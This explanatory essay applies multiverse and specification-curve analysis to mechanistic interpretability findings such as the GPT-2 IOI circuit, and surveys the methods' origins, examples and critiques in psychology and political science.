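# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis for interpretability claims

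## Interpretability findings and the analysis choices behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying what happens inside it. Researchers examine activations, the numbers that the network's parts pass to one another while it runs. A typical finding names a few of those parts and the job they do together. To reach such a finding, researchers must choose, among other things, how to switch a part off, how to measure the effect on the output, and which text to feed in. Most of these choices have several defensible options, and the field has not agreed on one.

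Social scientists developed multiverse analysis to address this problem. They run a study under every reasonable combination of analysis choices and report all the results. Each complete set of choices is called a specification and yields one result. A specification curve plots the results in order, with the choices behind each one shown underneath. An axis is a single choice together with its options, such as the four usual ways of switching off part of a model.

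### From a model to a number

GPT-2 small is a transformer language model from 2019. Researchers often study it because it is tiny by present standards. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP block reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means the token has a higher probability of coming next.

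In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a language model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. On their account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

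Such a set of heads is a circuit, a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that is supposed to carry out a behaviour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, object to the common habit of speaking of "the IOI circuit" as if there were only one. They define a circuit operationally, as a sparse part of the network that recovers much of the full model's performance, and point out that the circuit researchers find depends on how they represent the network, select connections and measure success. The IOI study illustrates where researchers make these choices.

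Wang and colleagues wrote 15 prompt templates, which are sentences with blanks for names, places and objects, and filled the blanks at random. In every template, one person gives something to another. Other templates would have suited the same task, and a circuit that works on these 15 might not work on them.

Then they needed a score. Their main one was the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(correct name) − logit(other name)

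A positive value means that the model ranks "Mary" above "John". Across 100,000 prompts, the average was 3.56, and the correct name ranked higher 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The two studies probably count successes differently, since the correct name can rank above the other name but below some third word. Another common metric is the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output before and after an intervention. It is the sum over all tokens of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)), where P(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model and Q(t) is its probability in the altered one. The divergence is zero when the output has not changed, and it also reflects changes unrelated to either name.

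Wang and colleagues also had to choose which components to study. They chose attention heads and left the MLP blocks running throughout, because removing any one MLP block except the first did little harm. But removing all the MLP blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task, so the choice to study heads left components that matter out of the explanation.

To find the heads, Wang and colleagues used a variant of activation patching that they named path patching. Activation patching takes three runs of the model. The first uses the original prompt, and the second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task needs. The third repeats one of these runs with a component's activation replaced by its activation from the other, and the researcher measures the change in the output. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether the component is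 necessary, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. Path patching applies noising along individual paths between components. In their corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the templates but used three unrelated names, so no name was the right answer.

Working backward from the output, Wang and colleagues found three heads in the late layers whose corruption sharply lowered the logit difference, and called them Name Movers. When they knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added the eight most influential of these backup heads to the circuit, though seven or nine would presumably have been about as easy to defend.

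Next they had to test the circuit, which meant running the model with everything outside it ablated. Ablation is the replacement of an activation so that the information it carries is gone, and researchers usually do it in one of four ways:

- Zero ablation puts zeros in place of the activation.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over some reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation that the model computes on another prompt. With a suitably corrupted prompt this is the same operation as activation patching.
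- Noise ablation adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens and uses the activations that result.

Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, including its average, which later components may depend on as a kind of constant. Mean ablation keeps the average over a set of reference prompts and removes what varies between them. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with prompts containing three unrelated names as the reference set. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, the average would still have contained the information that one name appears twice, which is a large part of the answer.

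All this leads to one number. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) for the average when only the circuit is intact. Then

faithfulness = 100 × F(C) / F(M)

F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Even the division involves a choice. Wang and colleagues averaged over the prompts and then divided, but one could also divide for each prompt and then average.

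They did not rely on faithfulness alone. By that measure, a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, looks slightly better than the one they published, missing F(M) by only 0.1. They preferred the larger circuit because it behaved more like the full model when they removed the same parts from the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the worst such removals, they found cases where the two differed by as much as 3.09, almost as large as the original effect. Whether the published circuit of 26 heads passes therefore depends on the test.

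Much recent work looks for features instead of heads. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to approximate an activation h as h ≈ Dz, where D is a large "dictionary" of learned directions and z is a list of their strengths, nearly all zero. Training balances the accuracy of the reconstruction against the number or strength of the features in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares five variants, which differ mainly in how they keep z sparse, and finds that none is best for every purpose. A researcher who wants to identify the features that carry out the IOI task must therefore choose a variant, a dictionary size and a layer before starting the circuit analysis.

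### Seven studies, seven methods

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) provides some direct evidence on whether other researchers would have made the same choices as Wang and colleagues. It breaks the ablation method down into six choices and records how seven studies from 2020 to 2023 made them. One of the six is direction, which is whether the researcher damages a clean run or repairs a corrupted one. Another is the target, which is either the circuit itself or everything outside it.

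| Subject of the study | Parts | Point of intervention | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Resampled | All | Repair | Circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Resampled | Specific | Repair | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Paths to discover, nodes to test | Mean | Specific | Damage | Everything else |
| Automatic circuit discovery | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Resampled | All | Damage | Everything else |
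| Python docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Resampled | Specific to discover, all to test | Repair | Circuit |
| Greater-than comparison | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Resampled | All | Damage | Everything else |
| Sports facts | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Resampled | Specific | Damage | Everything else |

No two rows match, though the greater-than and sports studies differ only in the token positions. It would be unfair to call every difference arbitrary, because the researchers had different questions and in several cases different models. Still, six of the seven studies resampled, and the only one that used the mean is the study usually cited for IOI. Miller and colleagues found that this study's 87% figure changes considerably when the method changes.

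For the six choices, Miller and colleagues list four kinds of part, three points of intervention, four replacement values, and two options each for positions, direction and target. That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations. Many of them make no sense, because repairing a corrupted run means putting clean activations back, so only resampling fits that direction. The finest kind of intervention, on whole routes from input to output, often takes too much computation to carry out. Excluding both leaves 160 combinations. With three metrics there are 480 specifications, and with three sets of templates 1,440, not counting the choice of dictionary or the cut-off for which heads to keep. Some of these would answer different questions from the others, so the number of true alternatives to any one analysis is smaller, but it is surely more than the one analysis a paper usually reports.

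### One result out of many

Selective reporting is the publication of the analyses that favour a conclusion without the others, on purpose or not. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed psychologists how much damage it can do. They simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one analysis was statistically significant at the usual threshold, which should happen 5% of the time. The rate was 9.5% when a researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average, 7.7% when they could collect ten more observations per group after a non-significant first test, 11.7% when they could control for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four options together, the rate was 60.7%.

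Simmons and colleagues then did it with real people. Students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song. The short write-up was accurate but left out a third song, many other questions the students were asked, and the fact that the team had checked the results after every ten or so participants. It also reported only the analysis that controlled for the age of each student's father, and without that control the effect was no longer significant. Simmons and colleagues attribute such results to ambiguity rather than bad intent. When the right decision is unclear, they argue, people readily persuade themselves that the one with the publishable outcome was correct.

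The usual error rates can fail to hold even when an honest researcher runs a single analysis, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. A researcher who fixes all the analysis decisions φ before seeing the data y reports the test T(y; φ), and the usual error rates hold. Somebody who fishes runs many tests and reports the best. An intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs one test but makes decisions that depend on the data. Other data would have led the same researcher to a different, equally reasonable test.

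Their examples include a survey which found that ovulation was associated with more liberal views among single women and more conservative views among married women. The theory behind the survey was consistent with this result, but it would also have been consistent with the reverse, or with a shift in one direction for everybody. The paper's comparison was therefore one of several that could have supported the theory, and its p-value was not adjusted for the others.

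The IOI study is a mild example of this. Wang and colleagues argue against zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and they add that it gave noisy results in practice. Both reasons are sensible and openly stated, but the second depends on the results. If zero ablation had given clean results, another careful team might well have kept it and published a different percentage.

Sampling error is less of a concern in interpretability than in psychology, because a researcher can generate 100,000 prompts in an afternoon. Gelman and Loken grant that many possible comparisons would do little harm where effects and samples are large and measurement error is small. However, more prompts do not help when two methods measure different quantities. Zero ablation and mean ablation, for example, could still disagree with unlimited prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score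 reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and a reader cannot separate the two from a single score.

It is hard to say how much selective reporting happens in interpretability. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's problems. They think papers often show selected examples or tasks on which a method does well, and may leave out failures and negative results. This is the judgement of people who know the literature, and a count would be better evidence. But interpretability researchers certainly face the conditions that Simmons and colleagues described, unclear decisions and a wish for a publishable result.

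How often would other competent researchers have reached the same conclusion if they had studied the same heads in the same model but made the other defensible choices? Is it worth running all those analyses to find out?

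## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work

Multiverse analysis got its name from *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016), which re-analysed the ovulation research that Gelman and Loken had criticised. In that research, Durante and colleagues (2013) had found a similar contrast between single women and women in relationships in both religious and political attitudes. Steegen and colleagues worked out what Durante and colleagues would have found if they had prepared the same data differently.

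### One survey, prepared 210 ways

The data came from two surveys, one of 275 women and one of 502. Steegen and colleagues listed five axes:

- which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility (five options)
- how to estimate the start of a woman's next period (two options in the smaller survey, three in the larger)
- which women count as single (three options)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three options)
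- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

Where they could, they took the options from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so that the original researchers would probably have accepted them. Between them, these papers had used five different definitions of high and low fertility. The analysis included an axis for relationship status because one badly worded answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe either a single woman or a woman in a relationship.

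In the smaller survey, the options multiply to 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 specifications. Sixty of these were inconsistent because they used one estimate of a woman's cycle length to decide whether to exclude her and another to decide where she was in her cycle. Removing them left 120. The same procedure gave 210 specifications for the larger survey.

Durante and colleagues had reported p = 0.012 for religiosity in the smaller survey. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Only 7 of the 120 specifications (6%) were significant, about what one would expect on average if fertility made no difference. The results were less clear in the larger survey, where 42% of specifications were significant for religiosity, 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting preferences and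 57% for campaign donation preferences.

Steegen and colleagues then laid out the p-values in a grid to see which choices mattered. For social attitudes, the result was nearly always significant if the women who gave the ambiguous answer counted as single, and not significant if they counted as being in a relationship. So half of the specifications gave a significant result largely because of how the researchers had worded a question. A better question would have removed that choice and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 specifications. Steegen and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse, and consider it the proper response to a result like this.

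They suggested the average p-value as a rough summary but did not propose a formal test. The average can be thought of as the p-value of a study whose specification was picked at random.

### Building and reading the curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, added a standard plot and a joint test in *Specification Curve* (2015), published in final form as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). Their main example is a 2014 paper which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal that published it later printed four critical letters arguing for other ways of analysing the data.

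The procedure starts with a list of the axes. For the hurricane study, Simonsohn and colleagues chose five: which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, what kind of regression to run, whether femininity should matter for all storms or mainly for destructive ones, and what to control for. The choice of storms shows why the list is worth making. The original researchers had excluded the two deadliest hurricanes, Katrina and Audrey, after running the regressions with them included. Simonsohn and colleagues considered six ways of handling extreme storms, from excluding none to excluding five.

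The next task is to decide which specifications are reasonable. Simonsohn and colleagues set three conditions:

1. The specification is justified, meaning that it tests the hypothesis in question.
2. It is statistically valid for the data.
3. It is not redundant. Someone who has already transformed a variable as log(x + 1) gains nothing by trying log(x + 1.1) as well, and would in effect be counting one analysis twice.

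They gave reasons for individual options. For example, they allowed a linear regression on the logarithm of deaths, partly because a well-cited paper on disasters had used one. They left out a model designed for data with many zeros, because only about 10% of the storms had caused no deaths.

Options that are reasonable separately can be a bad combination, such as mean ablation and the repair of a corrupted run. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, gives the example of combining a strict rule for removing outliers with a complex model in a small sample. Researchers also disagree about which specifications belong in the set, a dispute covered in the next section.

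The researcher then runs every remaining specification. The hurricane study had 1,728. If there are too many to run, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend a random sample of perhaps a few thousand. Some runs may fail, especially with complicated models. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that researchers should report which combinations failed instead of quietly switching to settings that work.

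The plot has two panels. In the upper one, each specification is a dot, ordered from the lowest estimate on the left to the highest on the right, so a reader can see how far the estimates spread and whether they cross zero. The lower panel has a row for every option on every axis, with a mark beneath each dot that used it. These marks help explain the spread. If the marks for an option bunch at one end, that option goes with low or high estimates. If they are scattered evenly along the row, the choice probably makes little difference.

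Simonsohn and colleagues' hurricane estimates ranged from about 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths for a feminine name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were positive, but only 37 of those were significant. The negative estimates required an unusual combination of choices, such as leaving out the year and using the logarithm of the damage in a linear regression. Even with the original researchers' choices about which storms to include and how to treat damage, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant, so the disputes in the four letters hardly mattered.

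### Testing the whole curve

These counts are hard to interpret on their own. Chance seems like a poor explanation for 1,704 of 1,728 estimates having the same sign. But if names had no effect, about 86 specifications should be significant on average, and only 37 are.

Both arguments wrongly treat specifications as independent observations. All 1,728 use largely the same set of fewer than 100 storms, and many of the analyses are nearly identical. If several deadly storms had feminine names by chance, almost every specification would give a positive estimate. In the extreme case where all the specifications are the same regression, they will agree perfectly on any dataset, including one with no effect.

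Simonsohn and colleagues therefore compare the observed curve with curves from data in which they know there is no effect. If chance decided who or what received the treatment, such data are easy to make. They shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else as it was, including the overlap between the specifications. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeated this 500 times. To compare the curves, they reduce each one to a single number. Then

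p = (number of shuffled datasets with a number at least as extreme as the real one) / (number of shuffled datasets)

For instance, 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets gave at least 37 significant results with the dominant sign, meaning the sign of most estimates in that dataset. This gives p = 425/500 = 0.85, so the real curve looks like one that chance would often produce.

The 2020 version uses three such numbers:

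- the median estimate
- the share of specifications that are significant and have the dominant sign
- a combined Z, for which one converts each p-value to a Z score (p = 0.05 corresponds to Z = 1.96) and pools the scores

The usual formula for pooling k results is Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)/√k. It assumes the results are independent, so shuffling is needed when they are not. For example, 12 identical specifications, each with Z = 1 (p = 0.32), give a combined Z of 12/√12 = 3.46. If the results were independent, this would be strong evidence (p = 0.0005), but here it is one weak result counted 12 times. The 12 specifications are also identical to one another in each shuffled dataset, so a combined Z at least this extreme occurs in about a third of the datasets, and the p-value is again 0.32.

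The 2015 version used the share of estimates with the dominant sign instead of the combined Z. It applied the test to the hurricane data and to a field experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs bearing randomly assigned names.

| Finding | Median estimate | Dominant sign | Dominant sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
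| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer calls | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

There is robust evidence that Black applicants get fewer calls, but only weak evidence that they gain less from a better CV. In the entry with p = 0.125, all 90 specifications agree in sign. Simonsohn and colleagues count a tie with the real data as half, so all 90 must also have agreed in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets, where names had no effect on calls. If the 90 results were independent, the chance of them all agreeing would be about 1 in 10²⁷.

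Shuffling does not work for observational data, because the variable of interest may be correlated with many others, so researchers use a bootstrap instead. They estimate the effect β of a variable x on an outcome y, then subtract βx from y. The new outcome, y* = y − βx, has no remaining linear relationship to x. They draw many samples with replacement from the altered data, run every specification on each sample, and compare the curves as before.

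The joint test can tolerate specifications that are individually unreliable. In a simulation with no true effect, Simonsohn and colleagues ran five regressions so poorly suited to the data that each gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the joint test's false-positive rate stayed at 5% or slightly above. But rejecting the null hypothesis only means that the data are hard to reconcile with no effect at all. The estimates in a curve that passes the test can still differ enough to lead to different decisions. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, also doubt that the null hypothesis for a whole curve matches what researchers take the result to mean.

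### Two curves from the same surveys

Steegen and colleagues expected most multiverses to be smaller than theirs, but most turned out to be much larger. The best-known example is Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's 2019 study of whether digital technology harms teenagers, which Orben describes in detail in a thesis chapter, *Improving Transparency*. The study used two American surveys and one British one, with 355,358 adolescents in all. Its analyses differed mainly in how they measured well-being, how they measured technology use, and whether they included control variables.

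Earlier researchers had picked and combined the surveys' many well-being questions in many ways, so Orben allowed the average of any combination as a measure of well-being. In the British survey, adolescents answered 24 such questions and their caregivers 25, which makes 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2 possible measures. With six measures of technology use and two options for the control variables, there are 603,979,752 specifications. Orben ran 20,004 of them, which covered each question on its own, the combinations used in earlier work, and a random selection of the others. The American surveys had 372 and 40,966 specifications.

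The estimates are standardised, so a β of −0.05 means that teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation higher have well-being 0.05 standard deviations lower. The median β was −0.035 in one American survey, −0.005 in the other, and −0.032 in the British one. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and Orben concluded that the association was probably too small to justify changing policy.

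Twenge and colleagues (2022), in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use is Linked to Poor Mental Health*, made their own curves from the same surveys and came to the opposite conclusion. They analyzed social media separately from other screen time, and girls separately from boys. The association for social media was about −0.20 among girls and −0.04 among boys. In *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small?*, Twenge objects that the 2019 study counted watching television, talking on the phone and merely owning a computer as screen time, which hid the result for social media.

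Orben's own figures partly support this. In the British survey, the median was −0.056 for social media alone, −0.003 for owning a computer and +0.013 for electronic games. Social media was one of the six measures of technology use, so it supplied a sixth of the specifications and had limited influence on the overall median. If Orben had listed three questions about social media instead of one, the median would probably have been more negative, even with the same answers from every teenager. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result in a multiverse to be the one most likely to be true. A result's frequency depends on how many options the researcher listed.

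However, other analysis choices in the British survey changed the results as much as separating out social media did. The median was −0.068 without control variables and −0.005 with them. It was −0.046 when adolescents reported their own well-being and about zero when their caregivers did. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations and specification curves to show that models which ignore confounders (other influences on mental health that also go with social media use) can lead to biased conclusions. If most of the specifications in a curve leave out the same confounder, most of them will be biased in the same direction, and running more of them will not correct the bias.

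Both teams disclosed their analytic choices, so a reader can trace the disagreement to particular axes. That would have been much harder if each team had published an ordinary paper reporting one regression. But the curves did not produce agreement, because one team asked about all screen time for all teenagers and the other asked about social media for girls.

### Twelve specifications for one attention head

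The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much one attention head in GPT-2 small contributes to the IOI task, and considers three axes:

- Ablation: zero, mean or resample.
- Metric: the logit difference, or the probability of the correct name.
- Template: A, in which somebody gives an object to somebody, or B, in which somebody says something to somebody.

That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications. The two metrics have different units, so the researcher expresses each result as a percentage fall from the intact model. KL divergence would have been awkward here because it is zero for the intact model, so a percentage fall would be undefined. The table below is a specification curve turned on its side, with the estimates in order and the choices marked beside them.

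| Fall in performance | Zero | Mean | Resample | Logit difference | Probability | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| 4% | | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| 5% | | ● | | | ● | | ● |
| 6% | | | ● | ● | | | ● |
| 9% | | ● | | | ● | ● | |
| 11% | | ● | | ● | | | ● |
| 12% | | | ● | ● | | ● | |
| 15% | | ● | | ● | | ● | |
| 27% | ● | | | | ● | | ● |
| 35% | ● | | | | ● | ● | |
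| 37% | ● | | | ● | | | ● |
| 45% | ● | | | ● | | ● | |

Using equally defensible analyses, one researcher could report that removing the head reduces the model's performance by 45%, and another that removing it slightly improves performance. The median reduction is 11.5%, and no results fall between 15% and 27%.

The jump comes from the choice of ablation method. All four specifications with zero ablation are at the bottom of the table, while the marks for the metrics and templates are spread more widely. The mean fall is 36% with zero ablation, 10% with mean ablation and 5% with resample ablation, a range of 31 points. The two metrics differ by 8 points on average (21% against 13%) and the two templates by 6 (20% against 14%).

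One can also divide up the variance. The squared distances of the 12 results from their overall mean of 17 add up to 2,532. For each axis, one takes the squared distance of each option's average from 17, multiplies it by the number of specifications with that option, and adds these up:

- ablation: 4 × (19² + 7² + 12²) = 2,216, or 88% of the total
- metric: 6 × (4² + 4²) = 192, or 8%
- template: 6 × (3² + 3²) = 108, or 4%

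The remaining 16, less than 1%, comes from interactions between choices, where the effect of one choice depends on another. In real data this part can be large, and then describing the effect of one axis by itself is misleading.

So the researcher should think hardest about the choice of ablation. If there is a good argument that zero ablation does not measure what the study is about, the remaining results run from −2% to 15%, and the head's role looks modest at best. Otherwise, the researcher should conclude that the head's importance depends on what one means by removing it.

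Papers usually state a conclusion in words, which requires a cut-off. Suppose the researcher decided beforehand to say that the head "contributes to the task" if removing it lowers performance by at least 10%. Seven of the 12 specifications would support that conclusion, so the modal share would be 58%. The flip rate, which is the chance that two specifications drawn at random disagree, would be 53%.

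A joint test would need a sensible null hypothesis. Resampling the prompts would test whether the effect is exactly zero, and with 100,000 prompts almost any head would probably show a significant effect. A more useful null hypothesis is that the head matters no more than other heads do. To test it, the researcher could run the same 12 specifications on each of the model's 143 other heads. If six of them had a median of at least 11.5%, p would be (6 + 1)/144 = 0.049, counting the head itself. This is only a rough benchmark, because heads in early and late layers do different work and are not interchangeable the way shuffled hurricane names are.

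### Early proposals in machine learning

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggested that machine learning researchers adopt multiverse analysis along with other reforms from psychology, such as pre-registration. They proposed reporting results for all reasonable hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before they train a model. Researchers often credit a new method with an improvement that really came from better settings. Bell and Kampman compare the possible analyses to the leaves of a decision tree, and do not regard a result as robust if it holds on only a few. They point out that pre-registration alone does not solve this problem, because it commits the researcher to a single leaf.

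Their short position paper has no experiments. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) reported two. The first replicated a comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, and found that claims about which was better depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The second examined why earlier studies disagreed about whether training on large batches of examples makes a model perform worse on new data. It found that the effect of batch size depends on the learning rate, so studies with different learning rates could reach different conclusions.

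A year later, *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposed multiverse analysis to guard against "fairness hacking", in which developers choose among designs or evaluations until a model appears to treat groups fairly. Linde and colleagues have since applied the method to social science that uses machine learning and language models, though they say it remains rare in that field.

Much of this work varies how researchers build or train a model. Interpretability researchers usually have one finished model and vary the way they measure it, which is closer to what Steegen and colleagues did with a finished survey.

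## Which analyses answer the same question

An estimand is the exact quantity a researcher wants to estimate. Two specifications with different estimands should give different results, so the difference isn't evidence that either is unreliable. For example, a country's mean and median income can be far apart even if its tax records are perfect.

One can write the result of a specification s as

result(s) = θ + (θ(s) − θ) + e(s)

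where θ is the quantity the researcher's claim is about, θ(s) is what the specification would give with unlimited data, and e(s) is sampling error. More data shrinks only e(s). If the middle term is not zero, the specification is either a biased answer to the right question or a correct answer to another question, and a specification curve looks the same in both cases. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, proposes a "robustness radius" for regressions, which measures how far the estimands of the robustness checks lie from that of the main analysis. But a large radius would not show which of the two explanations is correct.

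The main theoretical objection to multiverse analysis is that including enough specifications that answer different questions can make a sound finding look fragile. Adding more specifications also makes the result appear more thorough.

### A dispute over 3.6 billion estimates

Political scientists had this argument in 2025. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, produced about 3.6 billion estimates on four topics. For one topic, the generosity of welfare states, they used data on 33 countries and 18 possible influences, which can be combined into 262,143 sets of variables. They ran each set with every combination of seven samples of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four ways of allowing for constant differences between countries or years, and three kinds of standard error, for a total of 396,360,216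 regressions.

Most of the influences were significant (here p < 0.1) in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, and nearly all had many positive and many negative estimates. To find out why, Ganslmeier and Vlandas repeatedly drew a specification at random, changed one choice, and recorded whether the result switched between positive, negative and non-significant. From this and two other methods, they concluded that the sample and the measure of the outcome mattered more than the control variables.

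Some of this spread may reflect real changes over time. One period ran from 1980 to 2000 and another from 2000 to 2016, so an influence that stopped mattering around 2000 would look fragile even though each estimate was correct for its own period.

The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied in a letter arguing that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions. As Rohrer and colleagues summarise it, once Auspurg had fixed a clear estimand, many of the specifications were no longer justified, and those had produced much of the spread. The original analysis had combined uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about which question was being asked. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a notice from Auspurg's institute, adds that selecting models by how well they fit can also mislead. Ganslmeier and Vlandas had checked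 the best-fitting 10% of models alone and found much the same results, but a good fit does not show that a model answers the intended question.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, object that researchers disagree about what is justified, for example whether to test a theory of the welfare state on all the OECD countries, on the EU, or on Western Europe. They also point out that over 65% of the estimates in Auspurg's restricted set are non-significant, so the finding that stronger unions go with more social spending is still not robust. They are probably right about the unions. However, a non-significant estimate may just be imprecise, and imprecise estimates that roughly agree are a different problem from estimates that contradict one another. The reply does not refute Auspurg's point about where the contradictions came from.

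### Equivalent, not equivalent, uncertain

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, offer a way to sort the choices before running anything. They give three reasons why two options may not be interchangeable. One option may measure the thing of interest better, the two may target different effects, or one may give more precise estimates. Each choice then falls into one of three kinds:

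- Equivalent (Type E): there is good reason to expect the options to give the same answer, apart from noise. These choices belong in one multiverse.
- Not equivalent (Type N): some options are better than others for the question, or the options answer different questions. The researcher should drop the worse options or analyse them separately.
- Uncertain (Type U): nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better. The researcher should explore them in separate multiverses and not pool the results.

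Orben and Przybylski's study of teenagers and digital technology shows how measures can differ in quality. One of its well-being questionnaires has 25 questions, and the full score has a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of its variation is signal rather than noise. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that reliability falls to 0.39 for a score based on four of the questions and 0.14 for a score based on one. Noise in a measure pulls correlations toward zero, yet the study's specification curve included more than 15,000 shortened versions of the questionnaire.

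Their main demonstration is a simulation of 300 people in whom inflammation raises depression, with a true direct effect of 0.20. Four blood markers measure inflammation, three of them moderately well and one badly. Both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. A researcher who includes every choice that looks reasonable has 19 ways to use the markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, or 1,216 specifications. The estimates ran from −0.16 to 0.25 with a median of 0.01, and only 27% were significant, so most readers would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

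Much of the trouble came from controlling for fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be tired because they are depressed, so the control creates a negative association between inflammation and depression that hides the real one. Del Giudice and Gangestad then left fatigue out, fixed the other controls, and kept two ways of combining the markers and three outlier rules. All six specifications were significant, with estimates between 0.14 and 0.16. This is about as far below the true value of 0.20 as one should expect with imperfect markers.

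But a researcher who believed that inflammation causes depression partly by making people tired would have controlled for fatigue. Del Giudice and Gangestad also ran those six specifications and got a median of −0.02. Researchers can't use these data to choose between the two sets, because both causal theories predict the same pattern of correlations. Sorting the specifications therefore reduced 1,216 results to one disagreement about fatigue, which only outside evidence could settle.

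Rohrer and colleagues think the scheme makes sense in theory but depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it. Researchers could even decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their result. This is a serious weakness, although critics can at least challenge each placement if the reason for it is written down. Advocates of the method have accepted much of the argument. *Visualizing vastness* begins a multiverse analysis by naming a target estimand, and the guide by Short and colleagues includes checks of whether options are defensible and equivalent.

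### Three uses of a multiverse

How much a mixture of estimands matters depends on the purpose of the multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three purposes.

Multiverse analysis was originally used for criticism, as in Steegen and colleagues' re-analysis of the ovulation research. A multiverse used this way can mix estimands, provided the researchers being criticized could plausibly have tried each one. But it cannot establish the correct answer. A new study that measured fertility properly would be a better test of whether ovulation affects voting.

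Other researchers use a multiverse to persuade. Rohrer had run one on birth order and personality, and for almost every trait the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference between older and younger siblings. A multiverse persuades readers only if the results are nearly unanimous and they accept the list of specifications. Twenge and colleagues did not accept Orben and Przybylski's list, so the 2019 curves did not persuade them. Researchers can also choose not to report a multiverse that fails to support their conclusion, just as they can with a single analysis.

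The most ambitious use is inference, in which researchers who do not know how to analyse their data run every specification and look for the answer in the results. This fails when the specifications do not share an estimand. It can also lead researchers to assume that the most frequent result is the most probable, which Hall and colleagues (2022) call the illusion of probability. That assumption is unsafe because specifications are neither equally likely to be correct nor independent.

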